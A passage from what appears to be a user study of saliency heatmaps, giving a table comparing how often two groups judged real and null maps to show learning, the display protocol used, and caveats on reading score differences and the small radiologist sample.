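| Real maps judged to show learning | 76% | 70% |
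| Null maps judged to show learning | 38% | 22% |
| *d′* | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Correct answers when the map gave the planted cue the highest score | 68% | 74% |
| Standard deviation of repeated ratings | 0.17 | 0.15 |

A standard protocol would display each heatmap in Viridis at 0.5 opacity over a greyscale photograph, with a legend from 0 to 1. It would scale each map to its own maximum without clipping, so the colours would show importance relative to the highest score in that map. It would not include eye tracking. A public repository would hold the preregistered plan, pictures, scores and anonymous answers.

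The brackets give 95% intervals. A layperson would see a difference of 0.5 between two scores as about 0.31, so a developer should not rely on this display to show how much more one place matters than another. The radiologists' slope is higher, but 20 radiologists are too few to establish that they read the maps more accurately. The entry would no longer apply if the developer replaced Viridis with Jet or started clipping the scores, even if the saliency method stayed the same.
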